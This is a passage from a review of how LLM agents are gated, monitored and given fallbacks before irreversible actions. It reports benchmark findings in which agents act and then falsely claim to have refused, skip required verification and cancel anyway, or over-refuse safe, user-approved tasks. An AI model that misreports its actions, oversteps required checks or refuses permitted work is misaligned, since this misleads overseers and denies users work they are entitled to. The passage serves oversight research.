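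An agent's written reasoning may be available even when its token probabilities are not. In *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents via Semantic Abstraction Trajectories*, Kazeev and Ustyuzhanin split this text into chunks and ask another model which of two chunks is more abstract. A ranking model uses many such comparisons to place every chunk on a scale from broad plan to fine detail. A classifier then predicts failure from the shape of the curve these positions form, such as how the agent moves between planning and details.

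The classifier predicted failures of SWE-agent, which repairs software, with an AUROC of 0.89. Using it to discard weak attempts among DeepSeek-V3.2's five at each science olympiad problem raised accuracy from 58.2% to 68.0%, about 40% of the gain from a perfect choice among the five. At every level of coverage, the method beat a baseline that used only run length, which matters because long runs fail more often on many tasks. It did not work on GPQA Diamond or on reasoning from Qwen3-30B, so it too needs testing on each model and task.

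*Confidence Reasoning Graphs* (2026) breaks the claim that an agent succeeded into smaller claims, estimates confidence in each from the evidence in the transcript, and combines these estimates. It needs no graded runs. For an invoice, the smaller claims might be that the agent found the right supplier, read the right total and checked for an earlier payment. Unlike a single number, this breakdown would show a reviewer which claim was weak.

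### Scores that arrive in time

All of Bouchard and Chauhan's scores cover finished runs, and the features of Zhang and colleagues include the last step. Such scores can keep a wrong result from being passed on, but they come too late to stop a payment the agent made at step 12. To stop that payment, a gate needs a score that uses only the steps so far.

Such scores are much weaker, at least for web research. In the tests by Li and colleagues, no signal had an average AUROC above 0.60 halfway through a run, and none reached 0.70 even at the 90% mark. The AUROC of stated confidence rose sharply to 0.85 at the end. Combining five signals in a classifier gave no improvement at any point.

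Whether a gate is usable can depend on when in the run it checks the model's confidence. A gate that stopped every run with a stated confidence below 0.9 caught 76% of the failures when applied at the end of a run, and 88% of the runs it stopped had failed. Applied halfway through, it caught 96% of the failures, but only 64% of the runs it stopped went on to fail. Since 62% of all runs failed, the halfway gate was stopping nearly every run.

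Li and colleagues attribute this to changes of direction. In BrowseComp, one of the sets of web-search questions, the agent dropped its current line of search at least once in 87% of runs, and an average of 8.5 times per run. Low confidence in a search that the agent is about to abandon is weak evidence about the final answer. The correlation between confidence and correctness was below 0.15 up to the last change of direction and 0.3 to 0.5 five steps after it.

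The outcome of a run may be easier to predict when the work leaves lasting changes. On TerminalBench, where agents run commands on a computer, three models had AUROCs of 0.66 to 0.78 halfway through the run. A command that alters a file limits what the agent can do next, and agents changed direction less often on this benchmark. An invoice agent may be closer to this case once it starts writing to the accounts.

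Training can also improve an agent's confidence estimates early in a run. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) trained a small Qwen model with a reward based on the Brier score, comparing the model's stated confidence at each step with whether the run later succeeded. On average, this reward is highest when the stated confidence equals the true chance of success. Four variants of this training raised the AUROC over the first three steps on ALFWorld from 0.69 to between 0.74 and 0.79. The agent still completed about 20% of its tasks.

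A score can predict failure because the task is hard, because this attempt is going badly, or because the run has already lasted a long time. To separate these causes, Hathidara compared successful and failed attempts at the same task. On ALFWorld, the trained agents were no better than the untrained one at telling these attempts apart, but they had learned to predict sooner which tasks they would fail. In TextWorld, a set of text adventures, training did help distinguish attempts at the same task, but only in the first few steps. An agent trained this way could usefully refuse a task before starting it, but it may not detect that it has just gone wrong.

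Noticing errors quickly is important because the first one often comes early. In Lin and colleagues' ALFWorld runs that contained an error, the first came on average 35% of the way through for Qwen and 20% for Llama. At that step, the agents' average confidence in their action was about 85%. In about six in ten of these runs, the agent later got back to where it had been, measured by the steps still needed. But only 8 to 10% of the runs with an error succeeded, because the agents had used too many of their 50 steps on the detour.

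Training a monitor to spot the bad step in a run requires labels for individual steps, and the run's outcome is a poor substitute. *Monitoring Web Agents Without Internal Signals* (2026) points out that a failed run may begin with valid steps that also occur in successful runs, so labelling every step in it as a failure teaches the monitor to raise false alarms. Its method identifies the key step where the run went wrong and labels the earlier steps as on track. *AgentForesight* (2026) looks for the decisive error, the step whose correction would have turned failure into success. Earlier methods for finding that step assume that the run failed, which a live monitor can't know yet.

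Within a single step, it also matters when the score arrives. *How to Speculate about Uncertainty in Agentic Coding?* (2026) describes a monitor for closed coding agents in which a small open model reads the agent's text and supplies the token probabilities that the closed model doesn't reveal. A linear model turns them into a score for the agent's next action before the action reaches the computer. With an invoice agent, such a score would arrive in time to hold back a payment order.

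## Stopping before an action that cannot be undone

An agent can refuse too late. Suppose a user asks an agent to cancel an outbound flight and rebook a window seat on the next departure. *AgentAbstain* describes leading models that cancel the flight, discover that no suitable seat exists, and then report that the rebooking failed. The report is clear and true, but the user no longer has a flight. Unlike Schneider's fail-stop processor, which halts before others can see a wrong change, the agent stopped only after making one.

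A different order of steps avoids the problem:

1. Read the existing reservation.
2. Search the next departure for window seats. If there are none, stop and tell the user.
3. Book the new seat.
4. Cancel the old flight once the airline has confirmed the new booking.

The agent can stop at any point in the first two steps without having changed anything. If the booking fails because someone else has just taken the last seat, the user still has the old flight.

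### Reading, verifying and committing

*AgentAbstain* sorts tools into three kinds. Lookup tools read information, such as a reservation, and verify tools check a condition, such as whether a traveller's identity is confirmed. Neither kind changes anything. Commit tools make changes, such as cancelling a booking or sending an email. Of the 541 tools in the benchmark's test environments, 176 are commit tools.

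The gate belongs directly before a commit call. If a lookup goes wrong, the agent can repeat it. *Revisable by Design* (2026) explains that software can always roll back an agent's beliefs by cutting text from the model's context, but can only partly roll back changes to the outside world. A gate before every lookup would also keep the agent from collecting the evidence it needs, at a point when confidence scores for the whole run are still weak. Just before the commit call, the agent has the most evidence it will have before making a change it may not be able to fully undo.

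Some commit calls need a stricter gate than others, and the confidence threshold for each can be set with Chow's rule. Suppose a reviewer needs 2 minutes to handle a refusal. Deleting a wrong draft payment takes only 1 minute, so the agent should never refuse to save a draft. If it takes 10 minutes to recall a payment order before the bank executes it, the threshold is 1 − 2/10 = 0.8. If it takes 400 minutes to recover the money afterwards, the threshold is 1 − 2/400 = 0.995.

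*POLAR* (2026) scores each action from 0 to 1 by how far later actions could undo it. An action with an exact inverse gets the full score, and one that can only be compensated for at a loss gets less. An action that is reversible only within a limit counts as reversible only if it is still within that limit at the time. For instance, a ticket may be free to cancel on the day of purchase but not a week later. Actions that permanently use something up or have effects outside the system score 0.

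*MemTX* (2026), a memory system for agents, puts its gate only before irreversible calls. In its main example, the agent can't issue a refund until it confirms or drops its belief that the customer is eligible. When the gate blocks a call, it returns a structured refusal that includes the reason.

Stopping before an irreversible action requires someone to classify the tools correctly. The Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools, lets suppliers mark a tool as read-only or destructive. *Can You Undo It?* (2026) points out that, according to the standard itself, nobody should trust a mark unless they trust its source. Even a read-only tool can do lasting harm, since a search sent to an outside service may reveal something confidential.

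### 263 pairs of tasks

*AgentAbstain* contains 263 pairs of tasks in 42 simulated environments with working tools. The agent should carry out one task in each pair and refuse the other, in which a single change to the request, the data or the tools makes it wrong to act. For example, the request may no longer say which patient's record to send, or the calendar may show a meeting at 3 pm that the user believes is at 2 pm.

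In 166 pairs, the agent can spot the problem before calling any tool, because the request lacks a detail, is ambiguous, contradicts itself, asks for something drastic without justification, or needs a tool that isn't available. In the other 97, the problem arises only during the work, when a necessary tool fails, two sources conflict, or a new risk appears.

About half of the pairs ask the agent to change something, and the rest only ask for a report. To pass the refusal side of a state-changing pair, an agent must make none of the critical commit calls and must explicitly refuse or ask a question. Software checks the log of tool calls, and a language model judges the final message. Report pairs are graded on the final message alone.

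The main score, paired accuracy, is the share of pairs in which the agent gets both tasks right. An agent that always acts fails the second task in every pair, and one that always refuses fails the first, so both score zero. An agent that refuses everything could still look good if it were scored on hallucination rate. An agent that ignores the content and acts with probability *p* gets both tasks right with probability *p*(1 − *p*), at most 25%.

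The seventeen models averaged 45.7%. Gemini 3.1 Pro (59.5%) and Claude Opus 4.7 (59.4%) scored highest, a tie given the margin of error of about 5.5 points. GPT-4o scored lowest, at 33.0%. The models all date from spring 2026 or earlier, and the leading developers have since released newer ones, which may do better.

On average, the models passed 80.6% of the tasks they should have carried out but 59.1% of those they should have refused. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed 90.5% of the first kind and 65.4% of the second. Opus 4.7 was the only model that did better on the second kind than on the first, passing 79.0% of the tasks it should have refused.

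Skill at the tasks is a poor predictor of skill at refusing. Within each model, the correlation between passing one side of a pair and passing the other averaged −0.10. Newer Claude and Gemini models improved mainly by refusing better, while newer GPT-5 and DeepSeek models got better at acting and worse at refusing.

*AgentAbstain* also separates how well each model distinguishes the two kinds of task from how readily it acts. The first is like the ranking of a confidence score, and the second is like the threshold of a gate. The paper assumes that a model's evidence for refusing follows two bell curves of equal width, one for each kind of task, and measures the distance between their centers in standard deviations. This distance ranged from 0.99 for GPT-4o to 2.06 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which corresponds to AUROCs of about 0.76 and 0.93. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 were almost equally good at telling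 the tasks apart, but GPT-5.5 was much more inclined to act.

### What agents fail to notice

The kind of problem mattered more than its timing. Paired accuracy averaged 61% when a tool was missing or broken, 46% when the action was drastic or risky, 40% when information was missing, ambiguous or conflicting, and 33% when the instructions contradicted each other. One likely reason is that a broken tool returns an error message, whereas an agent has to infer that a request is missing information.

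Agents were no more careful when an action would change something. They passed 58.5% of the refusal tasks that involved a change and 61.8% of those that only asked for a report. The judge classified about the same share of final messages as refusals in both groups, 63% and 62%.

In one task, the user asked for a transfer of $5 million from a personal account. Three models ordered the transfer even though they had just read that the balance was $4,825. The simulated bank declined it for lack of funds. A test that checked only the final balance would have counted this as safe.

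### Refusing after the fact

The runs on tasks that agents should have refused had four outcomes:

| What the agent did | Share of runs |
|---|---|
| Refused or asked, without taking a critical action | 59.9% |
| Took no critical action, but never said that it was refusing | 17.8% |
| Went ahead without refusing | 19.7% |
| Acted, then claimed to have refused | 2.6% |

The second outcome does no direct harm, but it resembles what Avizienis et al. call fail-silent behaviour, because the next component can't tell that anything stopped. The last outcome is the rarest but also the most dangerous, because anyone who reads only the final message will believe that nothing happened. It occurred in 115 runs. Of these, 98 were on state-changing tasks, where they made up roughly 4% of refusal runs. The rate was 10.1% for GPT-5.1 and 8.6% for GPT-5.2.

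A developer therefore can't rely on an agent's own account of whether it stopped in time. The log of commit calls is better evidence.

The models could often have avoided acting too early. Seven models cancelled a flight before pointing out that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other, although the contradiction was in the request from the start. In tasks where the problem appeared only during the work, 74% of the failures came after a tool result had revealed it, 23% came in runs that never encountered it, and only 3% came from acting before it could have been seen.

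Luo, Wen and Wang (2026) studied the same question in *Agentic Abstention*. According to *AgentAbstain*, they altered existing web, terminal and question-answering tests to make some tasks impossible, then measured whether and how quickly agents stopped. Stopping quickly matters because every further step gives the agent another chance to do damage. In *AgentAbstain*, agents that stopped made an average of 0.5 to 2.7 more tool calls after the problem appeared, depending on the model.

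Another of its cases shows why the gate should be outside the model. The agent had to cancel a trip, but only if a verification tool confirmed the traveller, and that tool always returned an error. Of the seven models compared, only GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 refused to cancel. GPT-5.5 called the tool five times, got an error each time and cancelled anyway. Opus 4.7 never called the tool and cancelled after checking the traveller's account data itself. If the surrounding software had rejected every cancellation without a successful verification on record, it would have blocked all five wrong cancellations.

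### Telling an agent that it may stop

The simplest remedy is an instruction in the prompt. *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 12 models with ToolEmu, a set of 144 tasks in which a language model simulates the tools. The requests are harmless but leave out something important. In one, the user wants to move all their Bitcoin to the wallet address saved in a note, but the note contains two addresses.

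In the paper's example, the agent with the standard prompt sends the money to the first address. An agent told that it may quit at any time notices the ambiguity and sends the money anyway. A third agent, told that it must quit if it needs more information to act safely, stops and asks which address is right.

Permission to quit raised the average safety score by 0.17 on a scale from 0 to 3. The stricter instruction raised it by 0.40 and lowered the helpfulness score by only 0.03. The effect varied a lot between models. Claude 4 Sonnet quit 72% of the tasks, and its safety score rose from 1.01 to 2.22. Llama 3.1 8B never quit, and its safety score fell slightly.

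The average loss of helpfulness is small partly because helpfulness fell by about 0.10 for the six commercial models but rose by 0.04 for the open-weight models. ToolEmu had no matching set of tasks that were safe to finish, so it couldn't measure how often the instruction would make models stop unnecessarily.

*AgentAbstain* can count them. Its researchers added an instruction to check each request for ambiguity, contradictions and missing tools, and to refuse if any check failed:

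| Model | Instruction | Acted correctly | Refused correctly | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | None | 92% | 44% | 40% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Strict | 85% | 75% | 63% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | None | 87% | 43% | 37% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Strict | 88% | 67% | 58% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | None | 76% | 79% | 59% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Strict | 56% | 93% | 51% |

The instruction helped the two models that had refused too little but hurt the already cautious Opus 4.7, which refused 41% of the tasks it should have carried out, up from 19%. The researchers knew which problems the test contained when they wrote the instruction, so a developer should expect smaller gains. With a milder sentence that merely allowed refusals, Gemini 3 Flash got both sides right in 56% of pairs.

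### Checks in front of the tool call

*Designing for Doubt* (Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) compares instructions with checks that run outside the model. Its software intercepts each tool call and looks for three kinds of gap. If a required field is missing, the software blocks the call and names the field. If the agent hasn't confirmed the state of the system, the software queries that state up to five times. For calls that create a commitment, a separate model checks the conversation for the user's approval of that action. This model isn't given the agent's reasoning, which makes it harder for a planted instruction to mislead both models.

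They tested seven models on 120 hazardous tasks and 24 safe ones, all involving staff records or computer servers. In each cell, the first figure is the share of hazardous tasks the system stopped, and the second is the share of safe tasks it completed:

| Model | No policy | Policy in the prompt | Checks on tool calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 53%, 79% | 83%, 4% | 90%, 92% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 62%, 29% | 76%, 8% | 90%, 79% |
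| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80%, 46% | 82%, 63% | 91%, 92% |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 51%, 92% | 63%, 83% | 88%, 75% |

GPT-4o completed only one of the 24 safe tasks when the policy was in its prompt, even though the users had explicitly approved the actions. For all seven models, the checks stopped more hazardous tasks than the prompt did, and they usually let more of the safe ones through.

These results are preliminary because each safe task accounts for about 4 percentage points and all 144 tasks are variations on 24 originals. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian say that when the checks didn't stop a hazardous task, the agent had halted on its own without calling a tool. Those runs may have been harmless, but they left no structured record of a refusal.

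Some of the stops also came after the action. In the example of an unconfirmed state, the agent restarts a server and must then check that it is running again. The check can prevent a false report of success, but not a harmful restart.

### Robots that ask for help

An older approach uses the model's confidence to decide when to stop. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) applied conformal methods to robots that plan with a language model. For example, a person might tell a robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave when there is a plastic bowl and a metal one. The model writes four possible next steps, and the software adds a fifth, "an option not listed here". The model then gives each option a probability. The robot keeps the options above a cut-off and acts only if exactly one remains. Otherwise it asks a person to choose.

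The cut-off comes from 400 example scenarios in which the right option is known. For a 15% error target, the basic method picks the highest cut-off that keeps the right option in at least 341 of them. Ren and colleagues made this method stricter so that the guarantee would hold for 99% of possible calibration sets, instead of only on average across them.

For tasks with several steps, each example is a whole run, and its score is the lowest probability the model gave the right option at any step. A cut-off based on these scores keeps the right option on the list at every step of most new runs. The guarantee therefore covers the whole task, without the need to multiply the confidences of individual steps.

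In one test, a real robot arm sorted toy food with a target success rate of 75%. It completed 74% of the tasks but asked for help in 92% of them. Without help, it completed 38%. The guarantee limits the error rate, so a weak model can meet it only by asking often. The guarantee also assumes that people answer correctly, the robot can carry out the chosen step, and the text given to the model describes the relevant objects.

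### Confident and still wrong to proceed

That last assumption reflects a more general limit of confidence gates, which can miss errors that the confidence score doesn't measure. Suppose an invoice agent correctly reads a total of 12,000 euros from a clean scan, with a confidence of 0.99. But the company paid this invoice last week, so paying it again would be a mistake. A gate that checks only confidence in the total will let the payment through, however well calibrated the score is.

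Low confidence can reveal some reasons to stop. If a note contains two Bitcoin addresses, repeated samples might give different ones. Low confidence is less likely to reveal a missing approval or a duplicate invoice, because these don't make the output uncertain. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian's checks therefore depend on what the action requires rather than on the model's confidence. In some *AgentAbstain* runs, agents had already seen the problem and carried on, which also suggests that having the relevant fact in the context isn't enough to make an agent stop.

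Checks on an action's requirements, by contrast, can miss a wrong value. If the agent misreads the total as 10,000 euros, every required field is still filled in, the supplier is genuine and the manager may well approve the payment. Only a check on the amount, by arithmetic or a confidence score, might catch the mistake.

A payment call thus needs both kinds of gate. The software could require a matching supplier record, no record of an earlier payment of the same invoice, a confidence score above the threshold for the amount, and, for payments above some limit, a person's approval of the exact sum and recipient. It should search for earlier payments itself, immediately before the call, because another employee may have paid the invoice while the agent was working.

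## What happens after a refusal, and what it costs in throughput

When a gate holds back a doubtful payment, the supplier is still waiting for the money, so a fallback has to handle the refused case. The fallback can be another attempt by the same model, a stronger model, a question to the user or a human reviewer. Each takes time or money, and each can fail on the same cases that were hard for the first model. A wrong answer from the fallback is still a silent failure, and it arrives later than the first model's answer would have.

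### Another attempt

Retrying works best when the error was random, such as a tool timeout or an unlikely token choice. Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, trained a small Qwen model on logic puzzles, with 1 point for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for "I don't know". Whenever the model refused, they asked the same question again, up to 64 queries in all. Accuracy rose from 77.5% to 92.5%, and refusals fell from 19.5% to 0.5%.

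The remaining outcomes, including wrong answers, rose from 3% to 7%. So about a fifth of the refusals that retries resolved didn't end in a right answer, compared with about 4% of the answers the model gave the first time.

Retrying after a refusal can raise the rate of silent errors, because each retry is another chance for the gate to accept a wrong answer. Suppose that on one hard invoice, each attempt has a 5% chance of producing a right total that the gate accepts, a 5% chance of producing a wrong total that it accepts, and a 90% chance of a refusal. A single attempt fails silently 5% of the time. If the system retries until the gate accepts something, it fails silently half the time. Developers should limit the number of retries and include them when measuring the gate's error rate.

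Retrying does not fix an error that the model makes every time. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) calls an error self-consistent if 15 further samples all repeat the same wrong answer. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026), several people ran the same difficult science questions through GPT-4.1 with different prompts. On 28% of the questions, the model was confidently wrong for every person, although a few of the questions were ambiguous or had an incorrect reference answer.

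Reasoning can make a model more likely to repeat a wrong answer. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, switched reasoning on and off in the same models. In all ten comparisons, two independently drawn wrong answers were more likely to match with reasoning on. So if a gate refuses an invoice because the net amount and tax don't add up to the total, a reasoning model may well return the same three numbers on the second try.

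### A stronger model

In a cascade, a cheap model answers first and passes its low-confidence cases to a more expensive one. Burleigh (2026), in *Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?*, tested this on 2,100 decisions about whether a student's explanation met a marking criterion. The small model stated its confidence along with each decision. The table measures agreement with the majority of three experts by Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement:

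| Small and large model | Cases passed on | Kappa, cascade | Kappa, large model alone | Cost saved | Kappa on cases passed on, small model | Kappa on cases passed on, large model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5, Opus 4.6 | 7% | 0.802 | 0.819 | 76% | 0.21 | 0.47 |
| GPT-5.4 nano, GPT-5.4 | 47% | 0.763 | 0.770 | 49% | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, Pro | 13% | 0.783 | 0.810 | 81% | 0.25 | 0.51 |

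The Claude cascade did nearly as well as the large model for about a quarter of the cost. The small GPT model was underconfident, so it passed almost half of its cases to the large model, which removed much of the saving. The small Gemini model used only three different confidence values, and its cascade was the only one with a statistically clear loss.

The last two columns show the limit of this fallback. The large models did better on the cases passed to them than the small models did, but much worse than they did overall. Cases that are hard for a small model are often hard for a large one too.

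Bouchard (2026), in *Is Escalation Worth It?*, derives how much this shared difficulty costs. Let *a*₁ and *a*₂ be the accuracies of the two models. Let AUROC₁ measure how well the small model's confidence predicts its own correctness, and AUROC₂ how well the same score predicts whether the large model will be right. Averaged over all escalation rates, passing on the low-confidence cases instead of random ones raises accuracy by

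*a*₁(1 − *a*₁)(AUROC₁ − ½) − *a*₂(1 − *a*₂)(AUROC₂ − ½)

Suppose the small model is right 80% of the time, the large one 90%, and AUROC₁ is 0.85. If the score is unrelated to the large model's errors, AUROC₂ is 0.5 and the gain is 5.6 percentage points. If the score predicts the large model's errors equally well, the gain falls to about 2.5 points, because both models get many of the passed-on cases wrong.

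The same thing happened when Bouchard simulated confidence scores that predicted a model's own correctness with an AUROC of 0.9. On competition maths, escalating by these scores beat random escalation by 3.9 points when they reflected only that model's correctness, but did 1.1 points worse than random when they mostly reflected difficulty shared by all the models. A good AUROC alone therefore doesn't show that a cascade will help.

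With real scores, two-model cascades still beat the best single model at the same budget by 2.1 to 8.2 points on average across five sets of questions. Allowing a third model added at most 0.43 points and usually lowered accuracy slightly on new questions.

A wrong answer from the stronger model may look like confirmation if it matches the weaker model's error. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* found that on one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. The rate was somewhat higher for models from the same company. Choosing a fallback model from another company may therefore avoid a few shared errors, but far from all.

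### Handing over an agent's work

An agent can hand off a single step or the rest of its task. *Do I Need the Cloud?* (Younesi, 2026) tested single-step handoffs between two Qwen models on 100 scripted office tasks that took about four steps each. The small model completed 48% of the tasks on its own, and the large one completed 82%. A gate that sent 30% of the steps to the large model raised completion to 69%. Sending a random 30% of steps gave 60%, but the 95% interval for the nine-point difference just includes zero, so a larger test might not confirm the gate's advantage.

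*LEASH* (Wang, Oh and colleagues, 2026) runs a small open-weight agent on computer tasks and compares its hidden states with those from its past successes and failures. When the current state is too similar to those from failures, Claude Opus 5 takes over the rest of the task. With Qwen3.5-35B-A3B as the small agent, the system handed over 64% of tasks, completed 73.7% and cost $0.41 per task. The small agent alone completed 37.4%. Opus alone completed 72.9% at $0.51 per task, so the system matched it for about four-fifths of the cost.

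After a handover, the small agent kept monitoring the large one, and the small agent's uncertainty score flagged 31 tasks. Opus working alone had completed 51.6% of these, compared with 74.5% of the other tasks that the system handed over. The small agent's uncertainty was again a sign that a task was hard for both agents.

It therefore makes sense to ask whether the stronger agent would succeed, not only whether the weaker one will fail. In *TACIT-Switch*, Lei and Huang (2026) estimate the probability that the stronger agent would succeed and, if success is possible, when the handover has to happen. Starting with a small 4-billion-parameter agent, their method completed 48.5% of the household tasks in ALFWorld, the best result among the learned policies they compared.

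### Users and reviewers

Asking the user works when the user knows something the model can't find out, such as which of two Bitcoin addresses is correct. It doesn't help much if the problem is a blurred scan the user can't read either. An agent working at night may also have to wait until morning for an answer.

A human reviewer can look at the original document or call the supplier, and so can often resolve a case that every model would get wrong. But many of the cases that are hard for models are also hard for reviewers. In the marking test, Haiku's average confidence was 0.91 when all three experts agreed and 0.83 when they didn't. The experts also took longer over decisions where Haiku's confidence was lower. Burleigh notes that this doesn't show why low confidence and expert difficulty are related, but it does mean that refused cases probably take longer than average to review, and that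 a single reviewer is less reliable on them than on a random sample.

### Warnings that lower success

Handing a case back to the same agent with a warning can do more damage than having no gate. Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, trained a small model to predict at each step whether an agent's run would fail. On new tasks, its predictions had an AUROC of 0.94. When the predicted chance of failure exceeded 60%, the system either undid the agent's last action and let it try again, or left the action in place and added a warning. The researchers tested both methods with and without recalibrating the predictions.

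None of the four versions raised success on HotPotQA's search questions or on GAIA's assistant tasks. MiniMax-M2.1 had the largest drops. Its success rate on GAIA fell 30 points, from 46.7% to 16.7%, in the least harmful version, and to 12.2% in the worst. GAIA had only 30 tasks, but a drop this large is well beyond chance, and MiniMax also lost at least 25 points on 100 HotPotQA questions.

The condition for an interruption to help is simple. Let *p* be the share of runs that fail without interruptions. Interruptions rescue a fraction *r* of those runs and ruin a fraction *d* of the runs that would have succeeded. The success rate then changes by

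*pr* − (1 − *p*)*d*

This is positive when *p*(*r* + *d*) > *d*, which means

*p* > *d*/(*r* + *d*)

Vasudev and colleagues estimated these rates for Qwen3-8B in a pilot on 50 ALFWorld tasks. Interruptions rescued 12% of the failing runs and ruined 56% of the successful ones, so the threshold is 0.56/(0.12 + 0.56), or about 82%. The agent failed 89% of the time, which is above the threshold, so interruptions should help. The formula predicts a gain of

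0.89 × 0.12 − 0.11 × 0.56 = 0.045

or 4.5 points. On the full set of 202 tasks, the best version gained 2.8 points, raising success from 5.8% to 8.6%. The pilot's estimate of *d* was rough, because an agent that succeeds at 11% of 50 tasks has only about five successes to ruin in each round.

On HotPotQA, the same agent answered 58 of 100 questions correctly in one round. Interruptions turned 7 of its 42 failures into successes (*r* = 0.17) and 11 of its 58 successes into failures (*d* = 0.19). At those rates, interruptions help only if the agent's failure rate is above a threshold of 53%. Its failure rate was 42%, and interruptions reduced the number of correct answers by four.

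Most of the harm came from interrupting an agent that already had the right answer. All the losses on HotPotQA came from runs in which the agent would have answered correctly within the first two steps. In one run, the agent had the name of the "Roseanne" star who appears in *Scream 2*, but after three interruptions it ran out of steps before answering. For MiniMax, the share of questions left unanswered rose from 3.3% to 46.1%.

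Even if the system had predicted failures well enough to interrupt only runs that were going to fail, success on HotPotQA would have risen by only 4 to 8 points. Running each task twice would have raised it by 7 to 11 points, if the system could always pick the better result.

The same arithmetic applies to any fallback, with *p* as the share of refused answers that were wrong. In the SQuAD test, 43% of the answers that the probe's gate refused at a 95% target were wrong. A fallback that corrected 30% of those but made 25% of the right ones wrong would lower accuracy, because 0.43 × 0.30 is less than 0.57 × 0.25. A careful reviewer easily does better, but a retry by the same model may not.

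### Twenty steps with a gate

Suppose an agent needs 20 steps to handle an invoice, each step is right 95% of the time, and one wrong step spoils the result. If the steps are independent and there is no gate, about 36% of runs succeed (0.95²⁰) and the other 64% fail silently.

If 5% of all steps are wrong, a gate might accept 90% of steps, with 1% of the accepted steps wrong. Accepted steps that are right then make up 89.1% of all steps, and accepted steps that are wrong make up 0.9%. The refused 10% includes 4.1% that were wrong and 5.9% that were right, so the gate catches 82% of the errors, but 59% of its refusals stop steps that were right.

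What this does to whole runs depends on the fallback:

| Setup | Finishes correctly | Finishes silently wrong | Halts |
|---|---|---|---|
| No gate | 36% | 64% | – |
| Gate, any refusal ends the run | 10% | 2% | 88% |
| Gate with a perfect fallback | 83% | 17% | – |

If any refusal ends the run, only 0.9²⁰, or 12%, of runs reach the end. Of all runs, 10% (0.891²⁰) finish correctly and 2% finish with a silent error. This agent rarely produces a wrong result, but it completes less than a third as many invoices as it did without a gate. In about 5% of runs, the gate stops the agent only after letting a wrong step through.

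If a fallback resolves every refusal correctly, each step is right 99.1% of the time, and 83% of 20-step runs succeed (0.991²⁰). The gate refuses twice per run on average. But silent failures rise from 2% to 17% of runs, because runs that would have halted early now continue, and the additional steps can introduce undetected errors.

Several of these assumptions are generous, most obviously that the fallback is perfect. If it resolves only 80% of the refused steps correctly, 56% of runs succeed instead of 83%. If it resolves 59%, the gate has no benefit, because 59% of the model's original answers on those steps were correct.

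The gate itself is also better than most that researchers have measured on agents. Treating its decision as a two-valued score gives an AUROC of 0.88. Wang and colleagues' hidden-state score had an AUROC of only 0.58 to 0.61 at predicting whether an agent would fail its current subgoal during computer tasks.

The calculation also assumes that interruptions never throw the agent off course, which the MiniMax results contradict, and that the delay from two interventions per invoice is acceptable. Treating the steps as independent exaggerates the gate's benefit. Lin and colleagues found that errors tend to cluster in the same runs, so more than 36% of runs would succeed without a gate. The example also leaves out repairs, though agents can sometimes fix a wrong step.

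### Review capacity

Suppose a company processes 10,000 answers a day and sends every refusal to a person. The probe accepts 62.1% of answers to familiar questions, which leaves reviewers 3,790 cases a day. On unfamiliar datasets it accepts only 20.7%, which leaves them 7,930. In both cases the gate is set to target 95% accuracy among accepted answers, and about 57% of the refused answers were right, so false stops account for about 2,200 reviews a day in the first case and 4,500 in the second.

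If a review takes 2 minutes, one person can handle 240 cases in an eight-hour day. The company needs at least 16 reviewers for the familiar questions and 34 for the unfamiliar ones. If it has 17 and the questions become unfamiliar, the backlog grows by 3,850 cases a day. After five working days it holds more than 19,000 cases, nearly five days of work for the 17 reviewers.

Waiting times rise well before reviewers reach full capacity, because cases arrive irregularly. Reviewers can't use idle minutes in the morning to handle cases that arrive in the afternoon. For one reviewer, with random arrivals and review times that vary in the usual textbook way, the average wait is

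review time × load / (1 − load)

where the load is the share of the reviewer's time that the cases require. With 2-minute reviews, the wait is 2 minutes at a load of 50%, 8 minutes at 80%, 18 minutes at 90%, 38 minutes at 95% and more than three hours at 99%.

Waits are shorter when a team shares one queue, because a case can go to whoever is free first. If the 3,790 cases arrive at random throughout the day, 17 reviewers have a 93% load and the average wait is about a minute. With 16 reviewers, the load is 99% and the wait is 9 minutes. With 15, the queue keeps growing. If refused cases take 10% longer than the company expected, even 17 reviewers can't keep up.

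*SARC* (2026), a framework for governing AI agents, applies this kind of queueing model to human oversight. It treats oversight as ineffective if the expected wait for a reviewer is longer than the time in which someone could still undo the action. If no reviewer can respond in time, the system must deny the action by default. When the queue is full, every refusal therefore becomes a halt, as with the gate without a fallback in the 20-step example.

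A gate can reduce total human work and still make people wait longer. *Queue & AI* (2026) explains that checking AI output is usually quick, but errors that slip through can return later as long corrections, which hold up everyone behind them. Suppose an accountant receives 12 invoices an hour at random times and needs exactly 4 minutes for each. The average wait is 8 minutes. With an AI system, each invoice takes 2 minutes, but 4% of them need another 40 minutes to correct. The average work per invoice falls to 3.6 minutes, but the average wait rises to 27 minutes.

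### Review quality and gates that people switch off

The calculations so far assume that reviewers catch every error in the queue. Of the 3,790 refused answers in the first case, about 1,600 were wrong. If tired reviewers approve a fifth of these wrong answers, roughly 320 more errors will be released in addition to the 310 that passed the gate, about doubling the total.

Long queues could lead reviewers to check less carefully. *Queue & AI* points out that the time a reviewer spends on one case delays all the others, so careful checking adds more total delay when the queue is long, which gives reviewers a reason to do less of it. False stops may add to the problem, because reviewers who find that most refused answers were right may start approving them without looking.

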